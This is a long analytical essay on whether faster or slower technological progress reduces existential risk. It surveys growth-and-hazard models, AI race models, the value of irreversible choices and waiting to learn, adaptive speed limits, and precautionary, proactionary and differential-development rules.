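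With logarithmic utility (a coefficient of 1), the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption stays the same, while the value of the future grows in proportion to time. The hazard then falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. This decline is too slow, because the sum of 1/t over all future years is infinite. The table applies their formulas with 2 per cent growth and a 2 per cent discount rate.

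| Risk aversion | Hazard in the long run | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.5% a year | No |
| 1 | Falls in proportion to 1/t | No |
| 1.5 | Shrinks by 0.4% of its level each year | Yes |
| 2 | Shrinks by 0.7% of its level each year | Yes |

With a coefficient of 0.5, growth could even shorten humanity's expected survival. Humanity would last 200 years on average at a constant hazard of 0.5 per cent a year, but 1,000 years if growth stopped at a hazard of 0.1 per cent.

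Most economists' estimates of the coefficient are above 1, which supports Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument. But a high coefficient also means that extra wealth adds little to wellbeing, which is why Jones found that people should accept only a small risk of extinction to get it. An advocate who relies on a high coefficient therefore has to defend acceleration mainly on safety grounds, and cannot also claim that growth would enormously improve wellbeing.

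### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this second model from 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They use a coefficient of 1.5 and set the present hazard at about 0.1 per cent a year, the rate Stern used. In the simulation, the hazard rises for another 25 years to nearly 0.2 per cent, then slowly falls as society starts to give up consumption. The chance of surviving from now on is about 65 per cent.

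They then imagine that technology suddenly leaps ten years ahead. Society skips ten years of danger, which lowers cumulative risk by about 0.011. This multiplies the chance of survival by e^0.011, or about 1.011, raising it by about 0.7 percentage points.

That is a large benefit if humanity could have a very long future. But the leap in the simulation carries no danger of its own. If making the leap carried a separate 1.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the whole benefit would disappear.

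Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of the numbers behind the 65 per cent to make the rise and fall easy to see on a graph, so it is not a forecast. Less than a tenth of the remaining cumulative risk comes before the hazard peaks. The rest comes during a slow decline, in which the hazard eventually takes about 170 years to halve. Survival in the simulation therefore depends on centuries of good policy.

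### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad (2022) emphasised in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that few people had carefully defended the idea that humanity is in a temporary period of danger.

Thorstad considers the rise-and-fall model the best argument that the danger is temporary, according to the *Summary* of his later *High risk, low reward*, but he still finds it inadequate. He criticizes an earlier version from Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020). In that version, risk depends on how much people consume, so a rich society can reduce it by producing less for consumption and more for safety. Thorstad objects that the most worrying risks probably come from advances in technology, and consuming less would not remove knowledge such as how to engineer a virus.

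Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply briefly that the 2024 model is robust to this criticism. They are partly right, since the hazard now rises with technology itself unless policy changes. But the planner still controls the hazard by giving up consumption, and survival requires these sacrifices to reduce the danger faster than technology increases it (β > α). They accept that if this condition fails, catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, which would also destroy civilisation.

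Nobody has measured α or β for the most dangerous technologies. A rich society could pay for safer reactors, but it is much harder to see how it could pay to protect itself against a weapon that anyone can make at home. Thorstad's objection therefore remains serious for technologies that become cheap and hard to control.

### When safety does not speed up

The argument also assumes that everything affecting the hazard advances together, or that policy adjusts when technology does. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. In it, the hazard is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor that depends only on the date. As laws and institutions improve, this factor shrinks in proportion to 1/n², where n is one plus the number of centuries that have passed.

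Suppose the hazard starts at 10 per cent a century. If technology grows as n^0.5, the hazard falls as n^−1.5. The cumulative risk over all future time is then 0.2, which gives an 82 per cent chance of survival. If technology grows as n^1.5 instead, the hazard falls only as n^−0.5. It still falls every century, but so slowly that the cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

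Acceleration can do harm even in less extreme cases. Suppose a new technology will arrive in 20 years and the treaty needed to control it in 30. If the technology carries a 0.5 per cent chance of catastrophe each year until the treaty arrives, the ten-year gap brings a total chance of about 5 per cent. If the technology arrives ten years earlier and the treaty doesn't, the gap lasts 20 years and the chance rises to nearly 10 per cent. Avoiding ten years of other dangers, at 0.1 per cent a year, would offset only about a fifth of the increase.

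Some safety work is hard to speed up. Researchers can't find out in five years how a chemical affects people after 30 years of exposure, and governments that distrust one another may take decades to agree on inspections. But other safety work benefits from faster progress. Better computers help scientists design vaccines, for example, and cheaper sensors make it easier to detect a new disease.

Governments also seem unlikely to act as the planner would. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly 0.0001 per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the relevant effort, because it leaves out the cost of regulation and safety work done mainly for other purposes. But even a figure a thousand times higher would be only about 0.1 per cent of output, whereas the best level of spending in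 Jones's simulations, which covered AI alone, averaged 8.1 per cent.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation. In their model, technology makes the world safer largely by bringing severe regulation sooner. They add that their work does not support Andreessen if he thinks society should never restrict technology heavily. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* goes further than they do, using their argument to conclude that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". Trammell and Aschenbrenner say the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing a technology.

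### When experiments happen together

For transition risk, whether slowing down is safer depends on whether experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly risk proportional to the speed of development raised to a power, ζ. If ζ is 1, doubling the speed doubles the yearly risk but halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. For example, drawing balls from Bostrom's urn twice as fast does not change how many are black. Going faster reduces the total risk if ζ is below 1 and increases it if ζ is above 1.

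There are good reasons to expect ζ to be above 1 for some technologies. If two laboratories study dangerous viruses one after the other, the second can learn from the first's accidents, but if they work at the same time, both may make the same mistake. Regulators may also be able to examine one new technology carefully but not five at once.

In the December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner put the claim differently, writing that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". In a passage reprinted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they explain that faster growth increases transition risk if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. There may then be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk.

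The safest speed depends on the balance between the two risks. Suppose humanity will be safe after another 100 years of development at today's pace. State risk is 0.1 per cent a year, and ζ is 2, so doubling the pace quadruples the yearly transition risk. The table shows the total chance of catastrophe before humanity reaches safety.

| Yearly transition risk at today's pace | Half the pace | Today's pace | Twice the pace |
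|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.025% | 19% | 12% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 22% | 18% | 22% |
| 0.4% | 33% | 39% | 57% |

The safest speed, as a multiple of today's, is the square root of state risk divided by transition risk at today's pace. It is twice today's pace in the first row and half in the last. It is positive in every row, so stopping completely is never safest, but in the last row society should slow down. 2PM concludes from the paper that caution belongs "in steering and reinforcement, not in braking", but this doesn't follow, because a positive safest speed can still be lower than today's.

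Good policy can make speed safer. If developing technology faster is more dangerous, a sensible planner will spend more on protection. Some protections, such as monitoring sewage for new viruses, cover many experiments at once. In the 2024 model, with the simulation's parameters, once society has begun to give up consumption for safety, faster development lowers total transition risk as long as ζ is below 5.

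Until then, the limit is still 1. Society in the simulation makes no such sacrifices for another 25 years, so a modest acceleration now would raise the total risk if ζ were 2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also say that their formula exaggerates how much protection experiments can share, since every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They say this part of their work offers only limited lessons.

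### Racing between rivals

A planner acting for everyone can weigh the danger against the benefits, but competing companies may not. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety, so spending more on speed makes it more likely to win but leaves less for safety. When the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives.

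Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms race above a critical market size, even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that dropped out would still be exposed to a disaster caused by a rival's AGI. Suppose AGI would be worth £10 billion to the winner but has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm £100 billion. Winning has an expected value of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100, or minus £6.5 billion. Losing to a rival has an expected value of minus £15 billion. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although all would be better off if nobody built AGI.

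In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can make disaster more or less likely, depending on whether the market is above or below the critical size. This weakens the claim that wealth leads to safety, because even if people want more protection as they get richer, competitors may spend extra money on winning.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn that a country racing to AGI could be overtaken by a rival, start a war or lose control of the AI. Governments can't judge a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might expect to win a war. If a government fears that a rival's AI will soon be able to find its own nuclear submarines, it might also be quicker to fire in a crisis.

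Some experts doubt that AI could overcome the countermeasures protecting nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of this could be dangerous even if it is unfounded. If they are right, racing would raise the yearly risk of nuclear war, one of the state risks that acceleration is supposed to leave us exposed to for less time. They also think China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, so an American attempt to win could start a race.

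### If humanity's end comes forward too

Trammell and Aschenbrenner ask whether the speed of progress changes humanity's chance of survival. In an essay published by the research institute Forethought, Ord objects that bringing progress forward may also bring humanity's end forward.

Suppose this year is worth one unit of wellbeing and humanity's last year will be worth ten. Advancing progress by a year means skipping a year like this one. If the end has a fixed date, perhaps because of an asteroid strike, people lose one unit and gain ten, since they get an extra year at the highest quality of life. If the end comes from something that people do or invent, it also arrives a year early, so they lose one unit and gain nothing. Ord compares this second case to skipping an early track on an album that keeps getting better, because the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer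 song.

In this example, advancing progress is worthwhile if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that the end has a fixed date. Ord does not say whether the end is more likely to have a fixed date or to be brought closer by progress. He argues that historians can show that life has improved without showing which is true. The argument from the record is therefore missing a fact that could reverse its conclusion.

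A third possibility is that the danger is a state risk, which builds up over time, so skipping a year also avoids that year's danger. If the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year, skipping one year raises the expected value of the future by about 0.1 per cent but loses one year like the present. That is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1,000 such years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner may therefore have an answer to Ord, but it depends on progress making humanity last longer, and a record of rising living standards is not evidence of that. Progress could also protect people from natural disasters, but Ord considers the natural risk of extinction too small for this to help much.

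Speed may matter even if humanity survives. In the chapter *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord considers the possibility that humanity's values become fixed at some stage of its development. If a new technology fixed them, reaching it sooner would leave less time to improve those values first, and later generations might have to live with the result for millions of years.

### The facts that would settle it

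Whether slowing down is safer depends mostly on how much of the danger comes from technologies that already exist. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is close to the experts' median forecast of extinction in the 2022 tournament, which works out to about 0.08 per cent a year. But their forecast of extinction from nuclear war works out to only about 0.007 per cent a year. The experts saw a larger risk from AI, much of it from systems that nobody had built yet.

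On the experts' figures, skipping ten years of nuclear danger would avoid a risk of about 0.07 per cent. If reaching advanced AI ten years sooner gave researchers less time to make it safe, and this raised its risk from 3 to 3.1 per cent, that increase would exceed the risk avoided. On the superforecasters' figures, the risk avoided would be only about 0.01 per cent. Acceleration looks much safer if engineered viruses are already a serious yearly danger and faster progress would soon bring defences against them, but speeding up only the defences might then be safer still.

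Other evidence could come from how societies respond to danger. The case for acceleration would be stronger if countries spent a larger share of their income on preventing catastrophes as they got richer, and if safety research kept up when new technologies arrived faster. It would be weaker if busier laboratories had more accidents per experiment, or if companies cut safety testing when a rival was about to overtake them.

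## Irreversible choices and the value of waiting to learn

Nobody yet knows most of the facts that would show whether slowing down is safer. People who expect to learn them have a reason to put off irreversible choices, even when humanity's survival is not at stake. For example, a society that leaves an ancient redwood forest standing can still cut it down next year, but a society that cuts it down and regrets it cannot get the forest back.

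### The result of 1974

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed irreversible choices in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). The legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes their example in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). An authority must either preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging without knowing how much each use is worth. If better information will arrive later, comparing expected values as though today's decision were final makes logging look better than it is. Claude Henry also published a similar result in 1974.

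A choice that people can undo is therefore worth more than such a comparison suggests, because it lets them act on what they learn. This extra worth is its option value, which economists often call quasi-option value to distinguish it from what people would pay to keep a choice open because they dislike risk. Arrow and Fisher's result holds even for someone neutral about risk.

Sunstein quotes Fisher's later statement of the conditions. The costs or benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink over time, and at least one option must be irreversible.

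### A two-period example

Suppose a technology would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but has a 10 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 150. Adopting it now has an expected value of 10 + 10 − 0.1 × 150, or 5. Someone who had to make a final decision today would adopt it.

Now suppose that researchers will discover during the first period whether the technology is dangerous. A society that waits gets nothing in that period. It then has a 90 per cent chance of learning that the technology is safe and gaining 10, and otherwise does without it. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10, or 9, which is 4 more than adopting now.

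In general, if B is the net benefit of adopting later, the option value is

E[max(B, 0)] − max(E[B], 0),

where E means expected value. The left-hand term is the average result of deciding after learning the truth, and the right-hand term is the result of deciding beforehand. In the example, B is 10 if the technology is safe and 10 − 150 = −140 if it is dangerous. Its average is −5, so people who had learnt nothing would refuse the technology in the second period and get 0. The option value is therefore 9 − 0 = 9. It can never be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn.

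The answer changes if the harm is small and stops when use stops. Suppose a dangerous version does only 15 units of damage in each period of use. Adopting now brings a benefit of 10 in the first period, minus expected damage of 1.5. People continue in the second period only if the technology has proved safe, so that period adds an expected benefit of 9. The total is 17.5, compared with 9 for waiting. Trial and error works well here because people can benefit from the technology while they learn whether it is safe.

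With the original loss of 150, adopting now is also better if waiting teaches nothing, because waiting is then worth 0 and adopting now is still worth 5. Even a test that never raises a false alarm makes waiting the better choice only if it has at least a 71 per cent chance of detecting a dangerous technology.

A pause has no option value if nobody learns anything during it, and extending it has none once people know whether the technology is safe.

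### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting may teach nothing if a technology's harms appear only when people use it. David Collingridge, a British historian of science, described this problem, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to say what should change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses and users depend on it and resist control.

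The article *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of regulation and finds the problem real but often manageable. A new technology does not always bring a new kind of danger. For example, a factory may use a new process whose exhaust gases have effects chemists already know, so regulators can act before anyone is ill.

Collingridge considered nuclear power the clearest case of his dilemma, yet it has killed relatively few people. It was easier to control, even where knowledge was poor, because engineers built in several layers of protection and technically competent organisations ran a small number of plants. Control is harder when a technology causes harm in a new way, when the harm depends on how people respond to the technology, or when the technology has a wide range of uses.

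Regulators have often let harmful products spread and regulated them only later, as they did with car exhaust. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this as a success only if the environment can withstand the delay without sudden collapse or irreversible damage. Past successes are therefore weak evidence that society can safely wait to regulate a technology whose harm is permanent.

### When a small trial teaches enough

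A small trial can sometimes avoid the dilemma. In the two-period example, suppose society adopts the technology at 5 per cent of full scale in the first period, the benefits and any permanent loss are proportional to scale, and the trial reveals whether the technology is safe. If it is safe, society gains 0.5 from the trial and 10 from full use. If it is dangerous and the trial can't be withdrawn, society gains 0.5 in each period and loses 7.5. The plan's expected value is 0.9 × 10.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 7.5), or 8.8, almost as much as if society could learn whether the technology is safe without using it.

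The trial is much less useful if the danger appears only at full scale, because it then does no harm but reveals nothing about the danger. Expanding in the second period has an expected value of −5, so the best course after the trial is to stay small, for a total of 1. Adopting fully at the start is worth 5, so a person who goes by expected value should do that without a trial. If the permanent loss were 250 instead of 150, adopting fully at the start would be worth −5 and staying small would be better.

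Small-scale use is most informative when harm to each user does not depend on how many others use the technology, when the harm appears soon, and when the trial resembles later use. Many medicines meet these conditions. CFCs did not, because a few thousand refrigerators could not have thinned the ozone layer noticeably. A trial can show whether an antibiotic harms patients, but it reveals little about the resistance bacteria will develop once millions of people take the drug.

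### How quickly to adopt a transformative technology

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that every industry could use and that improves faster than the one it would replace. It may also lead to a disaster that damages every industry using it, and some of those industries would be unable to switch back to the old technology. The paper gives the example of chatbots in secondary schools, which might be impossible to withdraw even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

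In their model, people learn simply by watching time pass. If μ is the probability that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if it were, each year without one reduces μ at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

An industry should adopt the technology when the extra output is worth more than the expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss depends on the chance of a disaster, the chance that the industry can't switch back, and the damage that would follow. Industries with the least potential for damage should therefore adopt first. Others should follow as a disaster seems less likely and the technology's advantage grows.

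Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming. If it is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. The old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, and the discount rate is 4 per cent. Damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output, and half of the industries using the new technology could not switch back. The table gives the results of their formulas for two rates of improvement in the new technology.

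| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Industries that should be using it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | If it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, adoption starts slowly and then accelerates, but it takes longer to complete when the technology improves faster. One reason is that they assume a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Another is that faster growth makes the distant future a larger part of the total value, so a few decades of delay matter less than permanent damage. Bostrom uses similar reasoning to argue for putting safety before speed in settling space.

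This surprising result holds only if the damage in an industry exceeds what the new technology produces there. If the damage is smaller, faster improvement justifies faster adoption, although gradual adoption is still best.

Early delay also loses little in the example, because the new technology starts out no better than the old one. If it were 50 per cent better from the start and improved by 2.6 per cent a year, then under the same formula 12 per cent of industries would adopt it immediately and all of them within about 29 years, instead of 43. The case for waiting decades is therefore much weaker when a new technology is already far better than the existing one.

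In the model, private companies adopt the technology too soon because they count only the damage they expect to bear themselves. In one version, the damage is worth four times an industry's output, but the companies responsible bear only half of it. If the technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year in that version, all industries are using it by about year 31, which is 12 years too early. Companies may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

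A tax on using the technology could correct this if the government set a separate rate for each industry. A single rate would slow adoption but could not change the order in which industries adopt. If separate rates are impractical, the government could let low-risk industries adopt when they choose and make the most dangerous ones wait. All these policies require some knowledge of where the worst damage would occur, and if Collingridge is right, that knowledge may be hardest to get early on.

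### Learning by using the technology

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, shows how much depends on this assumption. He calls learning without widespread use "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which greater use makes people more likely to discover harm.

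Suppose a technology used at full scale brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 26 per cent chance that it also does 40 of damage in each period. Its expected value per period is 10 − 0.26 × 40, or −0.4, so people who can't learn from using it should refuse it. But if using it at full scale in the first period shows whether it is harmful, and they can then stop, they should adopt it. They lose 0.4 on average in the first period but have a 74 per cent chance of gaining 10 in the second, for an expected total of 7, so the information is worth the small expected loss.

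If they cannot stop, full adoption is worth −0.8. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering any harm equals the scale of use, so use at half scale has a 50 per cent chance of revealing it. Under that assumption, the best choice is to start at about 47 per cent of full scale and expand if no harm appears. This plan is worth about 1.4. Irreversibility is therefore a reason to start smaller, but starting small is still better than not starting.

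The possibility of learning by doing can also make optimists more cautious. People who would otherwise adopt an irreversible technology in full may start smaller, so that less of it is in use if they discover harm. If laboratory tests can reveal the danger instead, nobody needs to adopt the technology to learn about it. The chance to learn then gives optimists a reason to delay adoption if it is irreversible, but doesn't change their first decision if adoption can be reversed.

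Gans argues that laboratories are good at finding direct harms, such as a medicine's side effects, but may miss harms that depend on how people adapt. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change behaviour once everyone uses it. An early test could also make generative AI look worse than it is, because the technology may at first make students' work harder to assess and only later give them useful personal tuition.

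Gans's argument supports faster adoption only where use reveals the harm in time for people to respond. He also recommends preparing to limit the damage and supporting several designs, because otherwise there may be no practical alternative by the time the leading design proves harmful. He cites research on nuclear power, where military needs influenced the choice of reactor and possibly safer designs lost out.

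### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both ways of learning. In its model, a company decides in each period how far to expand a technology and cannot reverse any expansion. The company may know more than the regulator, and it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

One proposal is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of a technology at each date and changes as the regulator learns more. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it were in charge of expanding the technology. For example, it might allow 1,000 driverless cars this year and 10,000 next year if accidents stay rare. The company pays no tax or penalty as long as it stays below the cap.

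Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the company might learn or exactly how much risk it likes. The proof has two parts:

- The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. No policy could then do better than the regulator's own plan, so no policy can guarantee more.
- If the company knows more, it may stop short of the cap. Since it is keener on risk than society is, anything that makes it slow down should also make society want it to, so the result is at least as good as the regulator's plan.

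The second part explains why the company should be free to go more slowly. In their earlier paper *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), Koh and Sanguanmoo likewise favour rules that interfere as little as possible with a company's decision to stop, so that the company still responds to bad news.

They also prove that, when the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that both provides this guarantee and never gives a regulator reason to abandon it later. This matters because a company that expects the rules to change may expand early or hold back to influence them. The results still hold if a slower pace also gives people time to make the technology safer.

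The theorems assume that the regulator can estimate the danger, measure the technology's scale and enforce the cap. They also concern a single company, so they do not show how to restrain rivals in different countries. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

Their policy is much more flexible than a fixed pause. Writing in June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learnt a great deal by building them. The lack of harm is weak evidence against the letter. In the two-period example, waiting is the better choice beforehand even though the technology turns out to be safe nine times out of ten. The learning is a stronger argument against the letter, because people might have learnt less during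 a pause.

### Delay is irreversible too

An advocate of acceleration can object that caution also destroys options. A patient who dies while regulators study a medicine cannot benefit when they approve it. Sunstein argues more generally that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because nobody can relive the past. If the government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, people permanently lose the use of its oil during those years.

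Keeping options open can also require action. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so waiting for more evidence before cutting emissions is a commitment that is hard to reverse. But the cuts have irreversible costs too, because they require spending on equipment that may have no other use. The OECD makes the same point about policy costs in general, with investment in fishing fleets as a common example. Sunstein concludes that the decision depends on how likely and how large the losses from each option are.

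The two-period example already includes one loss from delay, the first period's benefit of 10, which a society that waits never recovers. If that benefit consists of lives saved, the deaths are already included, and counting them again would be a mistake. Waiting is still better because it has a 90 per cent chance of giving up a gain of 10, for an expected loss of 9, and a 10 per cent chance of avoiding a net loss of 130, for an expected gain of 13.

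Delay may have further costs, which belong in the same calculation:

- **A closing opportunity.** If a year's delay halves the later benefit, perhaps because a disease has spread too far to control, waiting is worth 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. Adopting now, at 5, is slightly better.
- **Another danger.** If going without the technology in the first period brings a 5 per cent chance of a different permanent loss of 100, waiting is worth 9 − 5, or 4. Adopting now is again better.

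Bostrom's calculations of the best time to launch superintelligence weigh deaths during the delay against a falling risk in much the same way.

Some losses are hard to put into numbers. Sunstein argues that people who call the extinction of a species irreversible often mean that the species was unique and that no sum of money is equivalent to it, but he does not conclude that its value is infinite. People can still compare such losses without giving each an exact price. In the original example, waiting has an advantage of 4, so they need only decide whether anything else the delay would destroy is worth more than 4.

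## Rules for continuing, slowing or stopping

Calculating the value of waiting requires probabilities and losses that governments and companies rarely know when they have to decide. Philosophers, campaigners and AI companies have proposed rules that require less information. These rules differ mainly in who has to prove what, so their recommendations differ most when the evidence is weakest.

### The precautionary principle

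Governments adopted a weak form of the precautionary principle in the Rio Declaration of 1992. They agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Anyone who wants a restriction must therefore show that the threat is credible, but does not have to prove it.

The rule works well for CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosol sprays in 1978 based on a chemical theory, seven years before anyone reported the loss of ozone over Antarctica. The rule is less helpful when people disagree about how serious a threat is or how much a precaution should cost. It only removes one excuse for delay, so supporters and opponents of a pause on AI could both accept it.

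A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a well-known strong form of the precautionary principle at a 1998 meeting at Wingspread, Wisconsin. It says that people should take precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof. Many countries regulate new medicines in roughly this way, and the rule works well in the case of thalidomide. Frances Kelsey of the US Food and Drug Administration asked the company for better evidence of safety, and it could not supply any.

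In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein mainly objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, including doing nothing. A nuclear reactor might leak radiation, so the principle forbids running it. If closing it means burning more coal, which also kills people, the principle forbids closing it too. Sunstein thinks people find the principle useful only because they notice some dangers and overlook others.

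A defender could reply that the burden falls only on new activities. That rule would always give an answer, but often an arbitrary one. It would favour coal in a country that already burned coal and nuclear power in a country that already had reactors, even if the risks were the same in both countries.

### Gardiner's narrower version

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to rescue the precautionary principle in his 2006 paper "A Core Precautionary Principle" by limiting it to cases where it gives a clear answer. His version uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is absurd as a general guide. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with a tedious, badly paid job who is offered a much better one in Chicago. Under maximin, she should refuse, because the worst outcome of accepting is that her plane to Chicago crashes.

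Gardiner applies maximin only when four conditions hold:

- The people deciding have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care little about any gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have outcomes they cannot accept.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not merely imaginable.

Harsanyi's traveller can ignore the rule because she knows that crashes are rare and the better job matters to her. Gardiner argues that the rule suits climate change much better. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the worst warming, people could live well while emitting less, and unchecked warming could be disastrous. Sunstein's objection is much weaker here, because people could tolerate the worst outcome of one of the options.

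The rule doesn't help when every option could end in catastrophe. Suppose an engineered virus might kill most of humanity unless people use AI to design defences, but the AI might also kill most of humanity. Then neither building the AI nor refusing to build it is the cautious option.

Whether the rule covers AI also depends heavily on what people hope to gain. In Jones's model with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, even infinite wealth adds little to wellbeing, so people who want AI only for economic growth may meet the condition about gains, but people who hope for Bostrom's 1,400 years of healthy life clearly don't. Gardiner's version is therefore a stronger argument against risking catastrophe for growth than against risking it to cure ageing, whereas Taleb and colleagues' argument about ruin applies to both.

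### The proactionary principle

In 2004, the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle as an alternative to precaution. More is a founder of transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology. He starts from people's freedom to innovate and places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. They must count the benefits a restriction would prevent as fully as the harms, treat natural and technological risks alike, and deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones. They should consider a restriction only if the possible harm is severe and significantly probable.

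This rule works well for the German reactors. It would have required the government to compare the risk of another accident with the deaths from the coal that replaced nuclear power, and Jarvis and colleagues' figures suggest that the rule would not have justified the closures.

More's principle works much less well for dangers with no record. A 1 in 1,000 chance of human extinction may not count as significantly probable, although it means an expected loss of eight million people now alive. But More also wants restrictions to be proportionate to both the probability and the size of the harm, which would support acting on such a risk. The principle is therefore inconsistent about the cases that worry critics of acceleration.

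When the evidence is strong, More and the Wingspread group would often reach the same decision. They would disagree when it is weak, as with advanced AI. The Wingspread rule would require developers to prove that the technology won't cause a catastrophe, while More's rule would require critics to prove that a catastrophe is reasonably likely. Neither side can do so at present, so the side with the burden of proof would lose. It makes sense to put that burden on the side whose mistake would be harder to correct, which means critics when the harm is recoverable and innovators when it is not.

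A government might also postpone the choice. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation of AI for now while building the government's ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear. They argue that some policies reduce risk without meaningfully affecting innovation. Their approach suits a danger with early, visible warnings, but it would fail if the first clear warning came too late to act on.

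### Changing the order of inventions

Bostrom proposed a different kind of rule in 2002, which he called differential technological development. He argued that society should slow dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up protective ones. He doubted that a ban could permanently stop a feasible and profitable technology, but thought people could still influence which technologies arrived first.

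Suppose a dangerous technology arrives ten years before the defence against it, and the risk of catastrophe builds up steadily to about 5 per cent over those ten years. Bringing both forward by five years doesn't change the risk, because the gap stays the same, but bringing only the defence forward by five years halves it. The rule therefore requires evidence about how technologies affect one another, but not an exact estimate of how dangerous each one is.

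Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in their 2022 paper "Differential Technology Development". They distinguish three ways in which a technology can reduce risk:

- **Safety technologies** make a dangerous technology itself less dangerous, as a containment building does for a reactor.
- **Defensive technologies** protect people from another technology, as a vaccine could protect them from an engineered virus.
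- **Substitutes** provide similar benefits at a lower risk, as solar panels do when they replace coal.

Low-carbon energy is the clearest success. Governments subsidised solar power when it was expensive, manufacturers learnt to make panels cheaply, and the price of electricity from new solar plants fell by about 90 per cent during the 2010s. People could see that this was useful without calculating the probability of a climate catastrophe, but coal's harms were already well understood. The rule is much harder to apply to a technology whose main dangers nobody has identified, because people would not know which defence to build.

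Buterin's version, defensive acceleration or d/acc, relies less on slowing technologies down. The "d" can also stand for decentralised or democratic. Buterin wants society to invest in protections such as air filters, early detection of epidemics and more secure software. He argues that when defence is easier than attack, people can be safe without a powerful authority, and gives the example of Switzerland, whose mountains helped it to stay independent and decentralised. If society misjudges which technologies are protective, it wastes money but does not ban a useful invention, because defensive acceleration forbids nothing.

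The approach works badly if no defence can arrive in time. Buterin acknowledged this possibility in a January 2025 essay. Although he champions decentralisation, he suggested a central control that could, as a last resort, cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would need fresh authorisation from several international bodies every week, and without it they would all stop.

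### Telling protective technology from dangerous technology

All three versions of selective acceleration depend on knowing which technologies protect people, but the same work can often both protect and endanger them. In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to learn which mutations health officials should watch for in nature, but critics feared that the results would help someone start a pandemic.

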